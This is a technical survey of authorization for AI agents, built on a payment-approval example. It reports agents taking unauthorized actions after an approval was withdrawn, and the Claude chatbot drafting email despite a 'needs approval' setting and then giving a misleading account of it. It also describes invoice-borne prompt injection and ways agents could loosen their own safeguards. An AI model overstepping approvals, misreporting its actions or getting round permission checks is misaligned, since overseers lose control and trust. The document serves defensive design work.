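The harness could also respond to an approval by replacing the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions. For example, "do not propose payments" could become "propose payments of up to 5,000 euros to registered suppliers". The harness can wait for a valid signature before it makes this change, but it can't make the model interpret the new text correctly. The model might still refuse to propose a payment, or it might propose one for 6,000 euros.

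Making the software around a model more permissive can leave much of the model's behaviour unchanged, as with OpenAI's cybersecurity models. OpenAI screens requests with filters outside the model and also trains the model to refuse some requests. Daybreak Blue, one of its access levels for approved security workers, removed the outside filters from GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red provided a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less often.

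OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often these models completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests because the model still refused nearly all of them, but changing the model made a very large difference. OpenAI wrote the test and chose requests that ordinary models tend to refuse, so the filters may matter more for everyday security work. The test also did not vary the system prompt. Still, it suggests that switching to a different model could work better than new instructions if a company wants an approval to change what a model is willing to do.

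### Verified identity and looser safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic both give verified users models with looser safeguards. Anthropic, for example, has let some hand-vetted users use models without its usual output classifiers. The current programmes are larger and have more formal rules.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) described a programme that reduced refusals for vetted security workers. In one example, a user asked for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. GPT-5.5 declined by default but wrote the demonstration for a user with trusted access. It still declined to test the demonstration on a live target, which only the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber did.

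OpenAI now runs the programme under the name Daybreak. It required individual users to set up a physical security key, the strongest account protection it offers them, by 1 September 2026. Even after approval, the looser safeguards are off by default. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation's owner first enables them for particular staff or projects. Someone using Codex through a ChatGPT account must then also switch them on before making a request. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI requires approval at the higher Red level, which individuals cannot apply for.

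Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October 2026, has three levels. Defense Access is open to individuals, who prove their identity with a government photo ID. The two higher levels are for organisations that test systems by attacking them. Red Team Access covers up to 75 approved users in an organisation, and Specialized Access covers up to 25. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. Both higher levels require a login method that resists phishing, and Defense Access will require one too from 15 December. In large organisations, an administrator assigns access to specific roles or workspaces.

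A mistake in the identity check can undermine these approvals. OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, and may ask those users to apply again.

These programmes approve a person or organisation for a broad kind of work, whereas the finance manager approves one payment. A hardware key can show who logged in, but not who wrote each instruction the agent later follows. A coding agent with looser safeguards still reads files from strangers, and an instruction injected into one of them may be more likely to produce something harmful.

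An agent may also be able to turn on the looser safeguards itself. In OpenAI's API, the software that sends a request turns them on by setting a field, so an agent that has the key for an enabled project could presumably do the same. A company could avoid this by keeping the key in a gateway that sets the field only after an approval.

OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misuse and misalignment. It advises Daybreak customers to compensate by running these models in isolated environments, specifying which systems they may access, and having a reviewer check actions that need higher permissions.

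### Signed instructions

A company could require a signature on every instruction that loosens the agent's limits. The manager would sign the instruction, and the harness would verify the signature before adding the instruction to the prompt. This would stop an outsider from submitting a fake instruction through the harness, and would leave a record of who authorised the change.

The protection ends when the text enters the prompt, where the supplier's unsigned invoice may still influence the model. The harness can label the signed part as trusted, but this only helps if the model has learned to respect the label. StruQ, a 2024 design by Chen and colleagues, is one of several defences that try to separate instructions from data in this way. Yu and colleagues cite later work by Nasr and colleagues, who found that stronger attacks could get past published defences of this general kind.

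OpenAI's completion rates were measured at fixed levels of access, so they don't establish how well signed instructions would work. An agent whose instructions change during a session may already have read an attacker's text, which could affect how it interprets its new permissions.

A signature is more useful when ordinary code acts on it. Iyer and Suresh Babu suggest signed authorization facts as future work for RACG. The manager's signature could then prove that a payment was approved, and the harness would verify the signature before showing the model the payment tool. An invoice claiming that the manager had already approved the payment might convince the model, but the tool would stay hidden.

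## How long a permission lasts and who may pass it on

Once the harness has verified the manager's signature and shown the model the payment tool, it needs a rule for when to hide the tool again. The permission could last for one payment, one task, or one session, or until somebody removes it.

To compare these choices, suppose the accounts agent makes two payment runs each working day, with five invoices in each run and a limit of 5,000 euros per payment. An injected instruction takes over the agent just after the day's first payment. The figures below assume that the gateway limits the number and size of payments but lets the agent choose the payee.

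| Permission lasts for | Approvals in 20 working days | Most the attacker could take without a new approval |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 200 | Nothing |
| One task (a payment run) | 40 | 20,000 euros |
| One session (a working day) | 20 | 45,000 euros |
| Until someone removes it | 1 | 45,000 euros that day, then 50,000 euros every working day |

In practice, standing rules may save fewer interruptions than this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. People who approved every action saw 18 prompts, while those who wrote standing rules beforehand saw 10.9 on average. Five of the 18 actions fell outside the rules' categories and ran automatically, so the rules saved only about two prompts. Participants had set 114 of the 140 rules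 to "ask", which leaves the decision for later.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, measured the harm from approvals left over from earlier tasks. They ran 508 AgentDojo attacks after 64 ordinary tasks in which a user had approved actions, and varied how much of each approval carried over. The attacks affected four of the six models they tested:

| What an old approval still covers | Attacks that succeeded, by model |
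|---|---|
| Any use of the same tool | 11.4% to 35.1% |
| The same tool on a limited set of resources | 1.6% to 11.6% |
| The same tool on exactly the same resource | 1.2% to 3.9% |
| Only the task it was given for | 0% |
| Nothing | 0% |

The other two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5, stayed at or near zero throughout. Old approvals caused the software to stop asking for approval of harmful actions, but did not generally make the models attempt more of them.

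The zeros may understate the risk, because the test counted any new approval request as stopping the attack, although a real person might approve it. The attacks also came in a later task, so the result for task-length approvals does not cover an attacker who takes over the agent during the approved task. In a separate test of three real coding agents, old approvals raised the attack success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points. A command the user had approved could stay the same while the files or programs it relied on changed.

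Even a permission limited to one task may last longer than necessary. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes Portico, which ends a permission when the agent finishes the step that needed it. For example, a coding agent gets access to a second file to complete a change and loses that access when the tests pass. Portico blocked all ten later attempts to reuse permissions that had ended. A version that granted the same permissions but never revoked them allowed all ten attempts, and both versions completed the same number of tasks.

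### Timed permissions on computers and phones

After a user enters a password, sudo accepts further commands without it for five minutes by default, with a separate record for each terminal, according to the Linux manual page *sudoers_timestamp(5)*. Each new sudo command restarts the five minutes. This is convenient for a person, but an agent that ran sudo every four minutes would never need the password again. Counting the time from the approval is safer for an agent.

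Phones tie some permissions to whether the person is using the app. Since Android 11, users have been able to choose "Only this time" when an app asks for their location, microphone or camera, according to Android Developers. CommonsWare's *Android R One-Time Permission Expiration Sometimes Kills Alarms, Jobs, More* (2020) reported that an app lost the permission after less than a minute in the background. The Next Web (2020) described a preview version in which an app could keep the permission by running a foreground service, which is work that stays visible to the user.

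Both systems use a rough sign that the person is still there, such as an active terminal or an app on the screen, but there is no such sign when an agent works overnight.

### What counts as a session

A session is a period when a system relies on one earlier check instead of making a new one. A precise definition must state what starts the session, what ends it and which programs it covers. With sudo's default settings, a session starts when the user enters a password, ends five minutes after the last sudo command and covers one terminal.

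For an agent, "session" can mean the user's login, the conversation with the model or the running program, and these can end at different times. Suppose the manager approves payments "for this session" and logs out at 18:00. The agent continues the same conversation overnight, crashes, restarts as a new program and then starts three sub-agents. The permission ended at 18:00 if the session is the login, ended with the crash if it is the program, and now applies to four agents if it is the conversation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes session-wide authorization as a single grant made in advance, so the manager would have unknowingly agreed to the overnight work, the restart and the sub-agents.

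Saved state makes it even less clear when a session ends. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how agent software saves and restores its work. LangGraph stores each history under a thread identifier, sets no default limit on how much it keeps, and lets a developer resume from an earlier point. The coding agent Cline can restore files and task history separately. E2B, which provides isolated computers for agents, can save the memory of a running machine and start several copies from it. If that memory contained a session token, every copy would have the token.

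### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

The network company Cloudflare proposes giving permissions to a single run of a task instead. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* groups all the work in that run together and treats tomorrow's run of the same job as a new one that needs new credentials.

An administrator first approves a template listing the permissions a type of task may have. When a run starts, the system keeps only those permissions that both the person and the service behind the run also have, then applies any limits set by the data's owners. The remaining permissions are the most the run can have. The run gets a credential that expires no later than the task does, and the model never receives the private key needed to use it.

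In Silverlock's example, a finance agent has ten minutes to compare a payment processor's report with two ledgers. It may also contact the processor's support desk and post a summary in a fixed format. When the report arrives, the harness removes the agent's access to the processor and the support desk before passing the report on. One ledger contains an injected instruction to send the full account history to support. The agent tries to follow it, but the harness rejects the request, and a separate network control blocks a direct connection.

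Permissions can only shrink during a run. A person may approve a risky action that the ceiling already includes, but anything beyond it requires a new run. Even with the manager's approval, the accounts agent could pay the supplier only if its template already allowed such payments. This rule prevents an agent from gaining wider powers after it reads a malicious invoice, but it also slows unexpected work. A ten-minute run would presumably expire while waiting for a manager in an hour-long meeting. Silverlock presents the model as a reference architecture and reports no tests of it.

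### When the manager withdraws an approval

Even a short permission can become wrong before it expires:

- 15:00: The manager approves the payment of 4,800 euros. The approval expires at 15:10.
- 15:02: The gateway checks the approval and prepares the payment, but the connection to the bank is down, so the run pauses.
- 15:04: The manager learns that the goods never arrived and withdraws the approval.
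- 15:06: The connection returns, and the run resumes.

The amount, payee and digest are unchanged, and the approval has not expired. A gateway that relied on its 15:02 check would make the payment.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, a paper that first appeared in July, proposes commit-time authorization. The system checks authority at the last point where it can still withhold the effect. For the invoice, it would require that:

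- the approval is still live and covers this exact payment
- the facts it relied on, such as the supplier's account number, are still current
- any steps that had to come first are complete
- the request matches the payment the manager approved
- nobody has cancelled this run

All the evidence that a payment is permitted has to come from the same approval. Suppose the manager approves the payment, the supplier's record changes, and the manager approves it again but then withdraws the second approval. A careless check might allow the payment because the first approval is still live and the second was based on the current record, even though no live approval is based on the current record.

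The check and the payment also have to happen as one indivisible step, or the manager could withdraw the approval between them. This is fairly easy if one database controls both. When they are separate, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a short-lived reservation for the exact action, which the other service uses up as it acts. The reservation should expire quickly because it stays valid until then, even if the manager withdraws the approval. A bank would have to support such reservations. If it doesn't, the gateway can only check the approval immediately before it sends the payment, which leaves a small gap between the two.

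Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories about approval failures that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code had since fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had not covered. In the other five, an approval still applied after a relevant change, such as a rewritten script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the set does not show how common the problem is in other products.

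An experiment tested whether models notice such changes themselves. Five models worked on 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent had begun, the approval or one of those conditions changed. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table counts runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorized action:

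| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's systems refused the rest. The three stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool. The results without a signal are partly unfair to the models, since in some runs they had no way to discover the change. But a real withdrawal can also come after the agent last checks, so the service itself has to check whether the permission is still valid.

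With the commit-time check in place, no unauthorized action went through, as the design guarantees. A coding test shows more about the check's effect on useful work. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed bugs and tried to publish the results after their approval had been withdrawn. A service that checked only the code's version accepted all 12 attempts, while one that also checked the approval accepted none. In 11 of 12 cases where the approval was withdrawn without notice, the agents then published to a test site for which they had separate approval, as their instructions directed. Compared with a simpler program making the same checks, Santos-Grueiro's software added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

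*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) reports a similar result for agents recovering from errors. Rechecking authority before each sensitive operation stopped all 112 operations that relied on outdated authority, while a system without the recheck stopped none. All 32 legitimate recoveries still succeeded.

The delay before a revoked permission stops working matters more for standing permissions than for permission to make a single payment. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that a 60-second delay could allow a fast agent about 6,000 unauthorized calls.

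### Stopping a used approval from returning

Suppose the manager does not withdraw the approval and the bank pays the supplier at 15:02, but the bank's reply gets lost. The agent sees an error and requests the payment again. Or the agent crashes, and the company restores it from a copy saved before the payment, when the approval was still unused. Wu and colleagues showed, with an invoice workflow in LangGraph, that one approval can lead to two payments after a restore.

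Commit-time authorization does not prevent this by itself, because the approval may still be valid. The system must also invalidate the approval once it has been used.

A single-use token is not enough either. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with one confirmation for a $500 transfer. The first token works, but the acknowledgement never arrives, so the agent requests another token. If the server records only which tokens have been used, it can issue a new one for the same confirmation, and the money goes out twice.

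Their system, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of the approval itself, which they call durable authorization state. The record identifies the action, the user's confirmation and how many times the agent may use it. Each permitted use goes through three states:

`issued → prepared → committed`

If the agent asks again, the server returns the existing record. Just before the payment, the server changes the state to "prepared" in a step that only one request can complete. It also computes a key:

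`k = H(record number, use number, tool)`

The gateway sends the key k to the bank with the payment. If the reply gets lost, the gateway tries again with the same k, and a bank that recognises the key returns the earlier result instead of paying twice. A receipt containing k changes the state to "committed". The company must keep the record out of any backup that it restores together with the agent, so that a used approval stays used.

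Xu and colleagues tested agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions. In 10,152 runs with an uncertain outcome, agents proposed the same action again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after delegation or a restart. A system that tracked only individual tokens issued a new token every time. CapLease and an ordinary server that kept the same records never did, so the protection comes from the records, not the token's format.

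In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the software, CapLease caused no duplicate actions as long as the receiving service recognised the key, but duplicates did occur with a service that ignored it. The three steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average. The system also has to recognise when two differently worded requests have the same effect. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of matching requests it missed from 13.9% to 0.9%.

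In the same tests, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) issued a second grant without a second confirmation. Yu and colleagues describe SUDP as requiring a new passkey signature for each grant, so this result may depend on how Xu and colleagues adapted the protocol.

CapLease and commit-time authorization can also lead to different outcomes. In CapLease, a withdrawal can no longer stop an action once the state is "prepared". If the gateway had reached that state at 15:02, CapLease would let it retry the payment at 15:06 despite the manager's withdrawal. Before each retry, a company that wanted both protections would have to ask the bank whether the earlier attempt had succeeded, then check the approval again.

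### Passing a permission to another agent

The accounts agent might delegate the payment to a sub-agent. Each handover should only narrow the permission, as when a macaroon is attenuated, but this does not always limit the total. If the accounts agent may make one payment of 4,800 euros and gives that permission to two sub-agents, neither token is wider than the original, but together they allow 9,600 euros. CapLease avoids this by reserving part of the original allowance for each sub-agent.

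The same problem arises when a company copies or restores an agent. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) requires that the system authorize an action at most once, however many copies of the run contain it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) treats a restored agent as a new generation, so the agent cannot recreate a permission the system has already retired.

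A token should also work only for the workload (a running program with its own identity) that received it. Engineers can tie the token to a private key that the workload holds, so someone who steals only the token cannot use it. One standard for this, DPoP, requires fresh proof with each request that the sender holds the key. Silverlock points out that the proof covers the request's web address and type but not its contents, so the harness must still ensure that nobody changes the payee or amount.

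Withdrawing a permission has to invalidate every token that came from it. A central broker can do this if it issues every token and records which earlier token each one came from. When the manager withdraws the accounts agent's permission, the broker can refuse the sub-agent's token too. But if the sub-agent has already exchanged its token for one issued by the bank, the bank's token may keep working until it expires.

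Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built and tested a broker that applies these rules. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They simulated an environment with 8,100 possible actions and ran 2,000 random delegation scenarios in which an attacker controlled a sub-agent. The sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions when the main agent passed on an ordinary token unchanged, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The ratio between these figures depends on the size of the simulated environment, so it is a poor guide to real systems. The more useful result is that the sub-agent's reach depended only on its task and would not grow as the company added systems.

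The broker also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens and 11 direct attacks on its design. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds. The tests did not use a live language model.

These results depend on the assumption that one program cannot impersonate another. When Dantuluri and Sundi let the attacker present the victim's identity, a stolen token worked. They state this assumption, but it may be hard to meet if several agents run commands on the same computer and can read each other's keys.

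All of this assumes that the permission started with one person. Silverlock describes an agent that serves a team, where Alice may see revenue data and Bob may not. If Bob asks a question and the agent answers from something it read on Alice's behalf, it leaks the data even though every token was valid. Limiting the agent to what both may see would prevent the leak but make the agent less useful to Alice. The system could label each piece of data with the permission used to obtain it, and check the label before anyone else sees the answer. But the labels would have to stay attached when the model combines several sources into new text, and Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that does this end to end.

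## What current agent frameworks do

In most agent software available in late 2026, the harness decides when to ask for approval, the question appears on the computer where the agent runs, and whoever is sitting there can answer it. Two popular coding agents can also send the question to another model. Some newer protocols come closer to the gateway that pays the supplier's invoice, but they leave parts of the work to the companies that use them.

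### Claude Code's permission modes

Claude Code's allow, ask and deny rules apply to particular tools and commands. A permission mode sets the baseline for everything else. Anthropic offers six:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the working directory, and read-only commands |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands in the working directory |
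| Plan | Reading and exploring, with edits blocked until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading, most edits in the working directory, and whatever a classifier model approves |
| Don't ask | Read-only actions and whatever a rule allows, with everything else refused |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

When auto mode first appeared as a research preview, Claude Code asked before every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Current versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, with a few exceptions, such as organisations that use Anthropic's health-privacy configuration. Runs with nobody at the terminal start in Manual, and Claude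 Code refuses any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged a way to give it.

Many users had already given the agent wider permissions than auto mode does. In August, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. About 48% of active command-line users had a standing rule that allowed any shell command, either directly or in effect, such as by allowing any Python program. Claude Code suspends these rules during auto mode and restores them afterwards.

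A Claude Code user can change the permission mode during a session by pressing Shift+Tab, without entering a password or passkey. But a session can enter bypass mode only if the user made that mode available at the start. In auto mode, the classifier blocks commands that send keystrokes to Claude Code's terminal window, because the agent could use them to change its own permissions. A project's settings file cannot select auto or bypass mode, but it can select accept-edits mode. A downloaded project could therefore let the agent edit files without asking, even if the user normally works in Manual mode.

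A user can raise an agent's permission mode for the rest of a session with one response. When Claude presents a plan, for instance, the user can choose a single option that approves the plan and switches the session to auto mode.

### Auto mode

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then allows read-only actions and most file edits in the working directory, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as running downloaded code, deploying to a production system, deleting cloud storage in bulk and granting access permissions. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

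When Claude Code itself sends the request to the classifier, it includes the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls but leaves out the tools' results. An instruction injected into a supplier's invoice therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, though it may still influence the tool call that the classifier judges.

The user can approve a blocked action by describing it in the chat. The message has to name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't let the agent overwrite a shared code history, because it doesn't name the branch. The approval normally covers one action. This resembles effect binding, except that a model interprets the approval and decides whether the action matches it.

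A prohibition in the chat works similarly. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier reads the restriction from the conversation each time, so compaction can remove it, as happened to Yue's instruction about her inbox. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. It returns to auto mode once the user approves the pending action. In a run with no user to ask, the agent skips the blocked action and keeps working.

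The classifier also reviews work the agent delegates to sub-agents. It checks the task description before a sub-agent starts, each action that needs review while the sub-agent runs, and the finished work before the main agent reads the report. If the last check finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a warning at the top.

Anthropic changed the default partly because of a study in which the classifier stopped dangerous commands far more often than paid testers did. It still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems. A tool's server can mark the tool as requiring user interaction. Claude Code then asks the user even if an allow rule covers the tool, and the classifier cannot answer for them. A company could use this to require a person's answer for every payment. However, the question appears on the agent's computer.

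### Adding a check with a hook

A company could add a passkey check to Claude Code as a hook, a command or web request that the harness runs at a fixed point. A hook that runs before a tool call receives the tool's name and arguments. According to Anthropic's *hooks guide*, it can deny the call, ask the user for approval, skip the usual prompt or leave the decision to the other rules. If several hooks return different decisions, the strictest one applies.

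A hook can block a call even in bypass mode, but its approval cannot override a deny rule. The main exception is that add-ons called mods can approve a call that a hook has blocked if the computer has no centrally managed settings and the user has not logged in through a Team or Enterprise plan.

When a hook fails, for example because its script crashes or the approval server it contacts is down, Claude Code typically reports an error and carries out the call anyway. The company can prevent this by setting the hook's `onFailure` option to "block", which a payment check would need.

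A command hook times out after ten minutes by default, which may be too short if the finance manager is in a meeting. In non-interactive runs, a hook can return "defer" instead of waiting. Claude Code then ends the turn but keeps the pending call, so the company's software can collect the approval and resume the run later.

Hooks can also rewrite a tool's arguments. Matching hooks run in parallel, and if two of them rewrite the same call, Claude Code does not guarantee which version runs. One hook could therefore get the manager's approval for a payment while another changes the amount. A gateway that checks the final call against the approval would detect the change.

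Developers who build agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK might put the passkey check in a function that Claude Code calls when no earlier step has decided whether to allow a tool call. This function is the last of six steps, after hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode and allow rules. Anthropic warns that a call approved at an earlier step never reaches the function. If the developer also listed the payment tool as allowed, the agent could pay without a passkey. Putting the check in a hook avoids this problem because hooks run first.

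### A passkey demonstration in Claude Code

In a public demonstration, embesozzi, a developer of identity software, connected a Claude Code hook to a passkey. When the agent attempts a protected administrative action through a gateway, a separate policy engine requires fresh approval. The gateway pauses the action and sends a message containing a WebAuthn challenge. The hook recognises the message, extracts the challenge and runs a local script that requests a signature from the user's authenticator. The action continues once the signature is verified.

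This division of work is sensible because the hook only carries the challenge to the authenticator. If somebody removed the hook, the agent would have no signature to present, and the gateway should refuse the action. If the hook made the decision itself, removing it would leave the action unprotected.

The demonstration runs entirely in the terminal, without a browser or second device. This is convenient, but an agent that controlled the computer might be able to change what the user reads before approving. According to embesozzi, each approval applies to one exact operation, but the published description doesn't explain how the challenge commits to the operation's details, and it includes no attack tests.

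### Codex

Codex relies first on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual setup for a version-controlled folder lets the agent read files, edit them and run commands in the working directory. The operating system blocks commands from using the network or writing elsewhere. If the agent needs to do either, it must ask, and by default the user decides. In other folders, OpenAI recommends starting with read-only access.

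Codex keeps the folders that hold its settings and the project's version history read-only, even inside the writable area. This makes it harder for the agent to loosen its own restrictions. In the cloud version, secrets are available while Codex installs the project's software, but Codex removes them before the agent starts.

For outside tools, whether Codex requires user approval depends partly on how each tool's server labels the tool. Codex always requires approval before calling a tool labeled as destructive. A payment tool whose developer left out the relevant labels could presumably run without approval.

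Codex used to offer a stricter policy, "untrusted", which required approval for commands that could change anything. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that OpenAI has retired it. The replacement requires approval only when the agent tries to go beyond the sandbox. A team that relied on reviewing every change now has to write rules for particular commands, such as `git commit`.

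OpenAI is also developing permission profiles, a new way to configure these limits. In the beta version described in OpenAI's *Permissions*, profiles do not combine with the older sandbox settings. If any loaded configuration file selects an older sandbox mode, Codex normally uses that mode and ignores the default profile. An old setting that a company forgot to remove could therefore override its profile.

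Users can have a second agent answer approval requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as changing the reviewer but not the permissions, since the sandbox stays the same and the second agent considers only requests that would otherwise go to a person. OpenAI separates the two roles because the main agent is trying to finish the task and may treat an approval request as an obstacle. Auto-review is optional, and Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) reports that version 0.147.0 of Codex CLI made it easier to select, with a single command-line flag.

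Codex's reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript, which can include tool results. Claude Code leaves tool results out of its classifier requests. Including them gives Codex's reviewer more evidence but can also expose it to injected text. If the reviewer fails or times out, Codex does not run the action. In the version OpenAI documented in May, Codex stopped the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

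A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry in the same context. This approval is narrower than a standing rule. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can deny it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

### Research proposals and commercial products

Michael and Roesner compared commercial agents with the 21 research proposals they reviewed. The proposals mostly aim to save users work, express permissions formally, and enforce them with predictable code. Twelve reduced the user's work, eleven had a formal basis and twelve had predictable enforcement, but none fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let a user change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions.

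The commercial agents did better at letting users change permissions later but worse on the other aims. Michael and Roesner tested five of them: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They gave each agent access to a test email account or a folder if it supported this, tried every available setting, and then withdrew the access. The agents tended either to ask the user very often or to leave decisions to a model the user could not control.

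The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting for each tool. With this setting on, Claude created an email draft without asking for approval, and the log marked the tool call as requiring none. When asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from the prompt. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. Only blocking the tool entirely prevented it.

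Researchers found no way within Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, to withdraw access to a folder. A new session started without the permission, but an old session kept it and could use it again if the user returned to it. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that its permissions covered. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings and could open Gmail without asking.

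Most of these tests date from late May and early June 2026. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default in Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on three of its plans. The findings about Claude in particular may therefore be out of date, but they still show that a setting's name can be a poor guide to what the software does.

### Ten developer frameworks

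Companies that build their own agents often use a framework that can pause for approval. An audit by Mellafe Zuvic found that LangGraph and LlamaIndex did not check a payment's arguments by default. Human approval should help, but Kodathala and colleagues found that the payment executed may differ from the one the person approved.

They audited ten frameworks and related software packages. For nine of them, they wrote a test program and ran it in an isolated environment with a stand-in for the model, so that the results did not depend on a model's behaviour. For the tenth, OpenClaw, they read the released code. One package, smolagents, had no built-in approval feature. CrewAI and AutoGen each had two ways to involve a person, so the results have twelve rows. They did not audit Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

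The binding test checked who could change an action after approval. Approvers may legitimately edit the arguments, so their edits did not count as a failure. A framework failed if someone who could call its ordinary "resume" function could also change what ran. It passed partially if it blocked changes by that caller but not by someone who could write to the database holding the paused work, and passed fully if it blocked both.

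| Approval feature | Binding | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Passed | It refused to resume if the arguments had changed |
| AutoGen code approval | Passed | It ran exactly the code that the person approved |
| Model Context Protocol Python SDK | Passed | The arguments stayed on the server |
| Google ADK | Partial | It rejected mismatched approvals, but someone with access to the session database could change the arguments |
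| LangGraph | Failed | It ran whatever arguments were in the saved work when it resumed |
| Agno | Failed | It ran whatever arguments were in the saved work when it resumed |
| Pydantic AI | Failed | It took the arguments from a message history supplied by the caller |
| CrewAI tool-call approval | Failed | A later hook could change the approved arguments |

The four failures have much the same cause. The framework stores the approval as a plain "yes", separately from the arguments. Suppose the accounts agent runs on LangGraph and the manager approves 4,800 euros for the supplier. Before the run resumes, someone who controls the saved work replaces the supplier's account number. LangGraph then accepts the "yes", and the agent pays the new account. Kodathala and colleagues rated the CrewAI problem as less severe.

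An earlier report had already described Agno's failure, which it called Loopjacking, in versions up to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues found that the same substitution worked in 3.0.10 and in 3.1.3, the newest version they tested. Version 3.1.3 had fixed a related problem, in which repeating a call could run it twice.

In five frameworks, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, an approval worked only once during a normal run but worked again if somebody restored the run to an earlier point. The approval features in CrewAI and AutoGen avoided this by asking for a new approval for every call.

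Kodathala and colleagues could test flooding on seven features, none of which limited the number of approval requests. In five of them, a single turn by the model created 20 pending approvals. The researchers also concluded from the code and documentation that none of the frameworks produced a signed record that an outsider could verify. The frameworks stored each approval as an unsigned value in the run's state, so an auditor would have to trust whoever controlled that state.

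A framework's designers may reasonably expect the surrounding application to provide some of this protection. Kodathala and colleagues tested the approval features as documented, and a developer can close several of the gaps:

- Display the actual arguments carefully, with invisible characters marked.
- Store each approval with a random value that the system accepts only once, outside any state that a restore can reset.
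- Let only a trusted service resume a paused run.

The developer would also have to add a limit on requests, and a signature if the company needs evidence for an auditor. The application would then contain much of what a separate gateway provides, but the approval function would still run in the same process as the agent, which Kodathala and colleagues assume the attacker controls.

### Scope step-up and URL mode in the Model Context Protocol

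The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives outside services two ways to respond when an agent needs more access than it has. Both are part of the 28 July 2026 revision, which Codex supported by 7 August, according to Vaughan.

Scope step-up applies when a token covers too few kinds of action. Suppose the company's gateway connects to the bank's MCP server with a token for reading balances, then tries to make a payment. The server rejects the request with the error `insufficient_scope` and lists the scopes it requires. The gateway requests a token with those scopes from the authorization server and retries the payment.

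The authorization server decides whether to involve the finance manager. If the manager has already consented to payments, the server may issue the new token without contacting anybody. The token would cover payments in general until it expired, so scope step-up alone does not prove that the manager is present or limit the gateway to one invoice.

MCP also has no standard way for a server to require a fresh login. The bank can report that the token's scope is too narrow, but not that the manager's last login, six hours ago, is too old. RFC 9470 defines a message for this in ordinary OAuth services. A bank and a gateway could agree to use it alongside MCP, but the bank could not expect every MCP client to support it.

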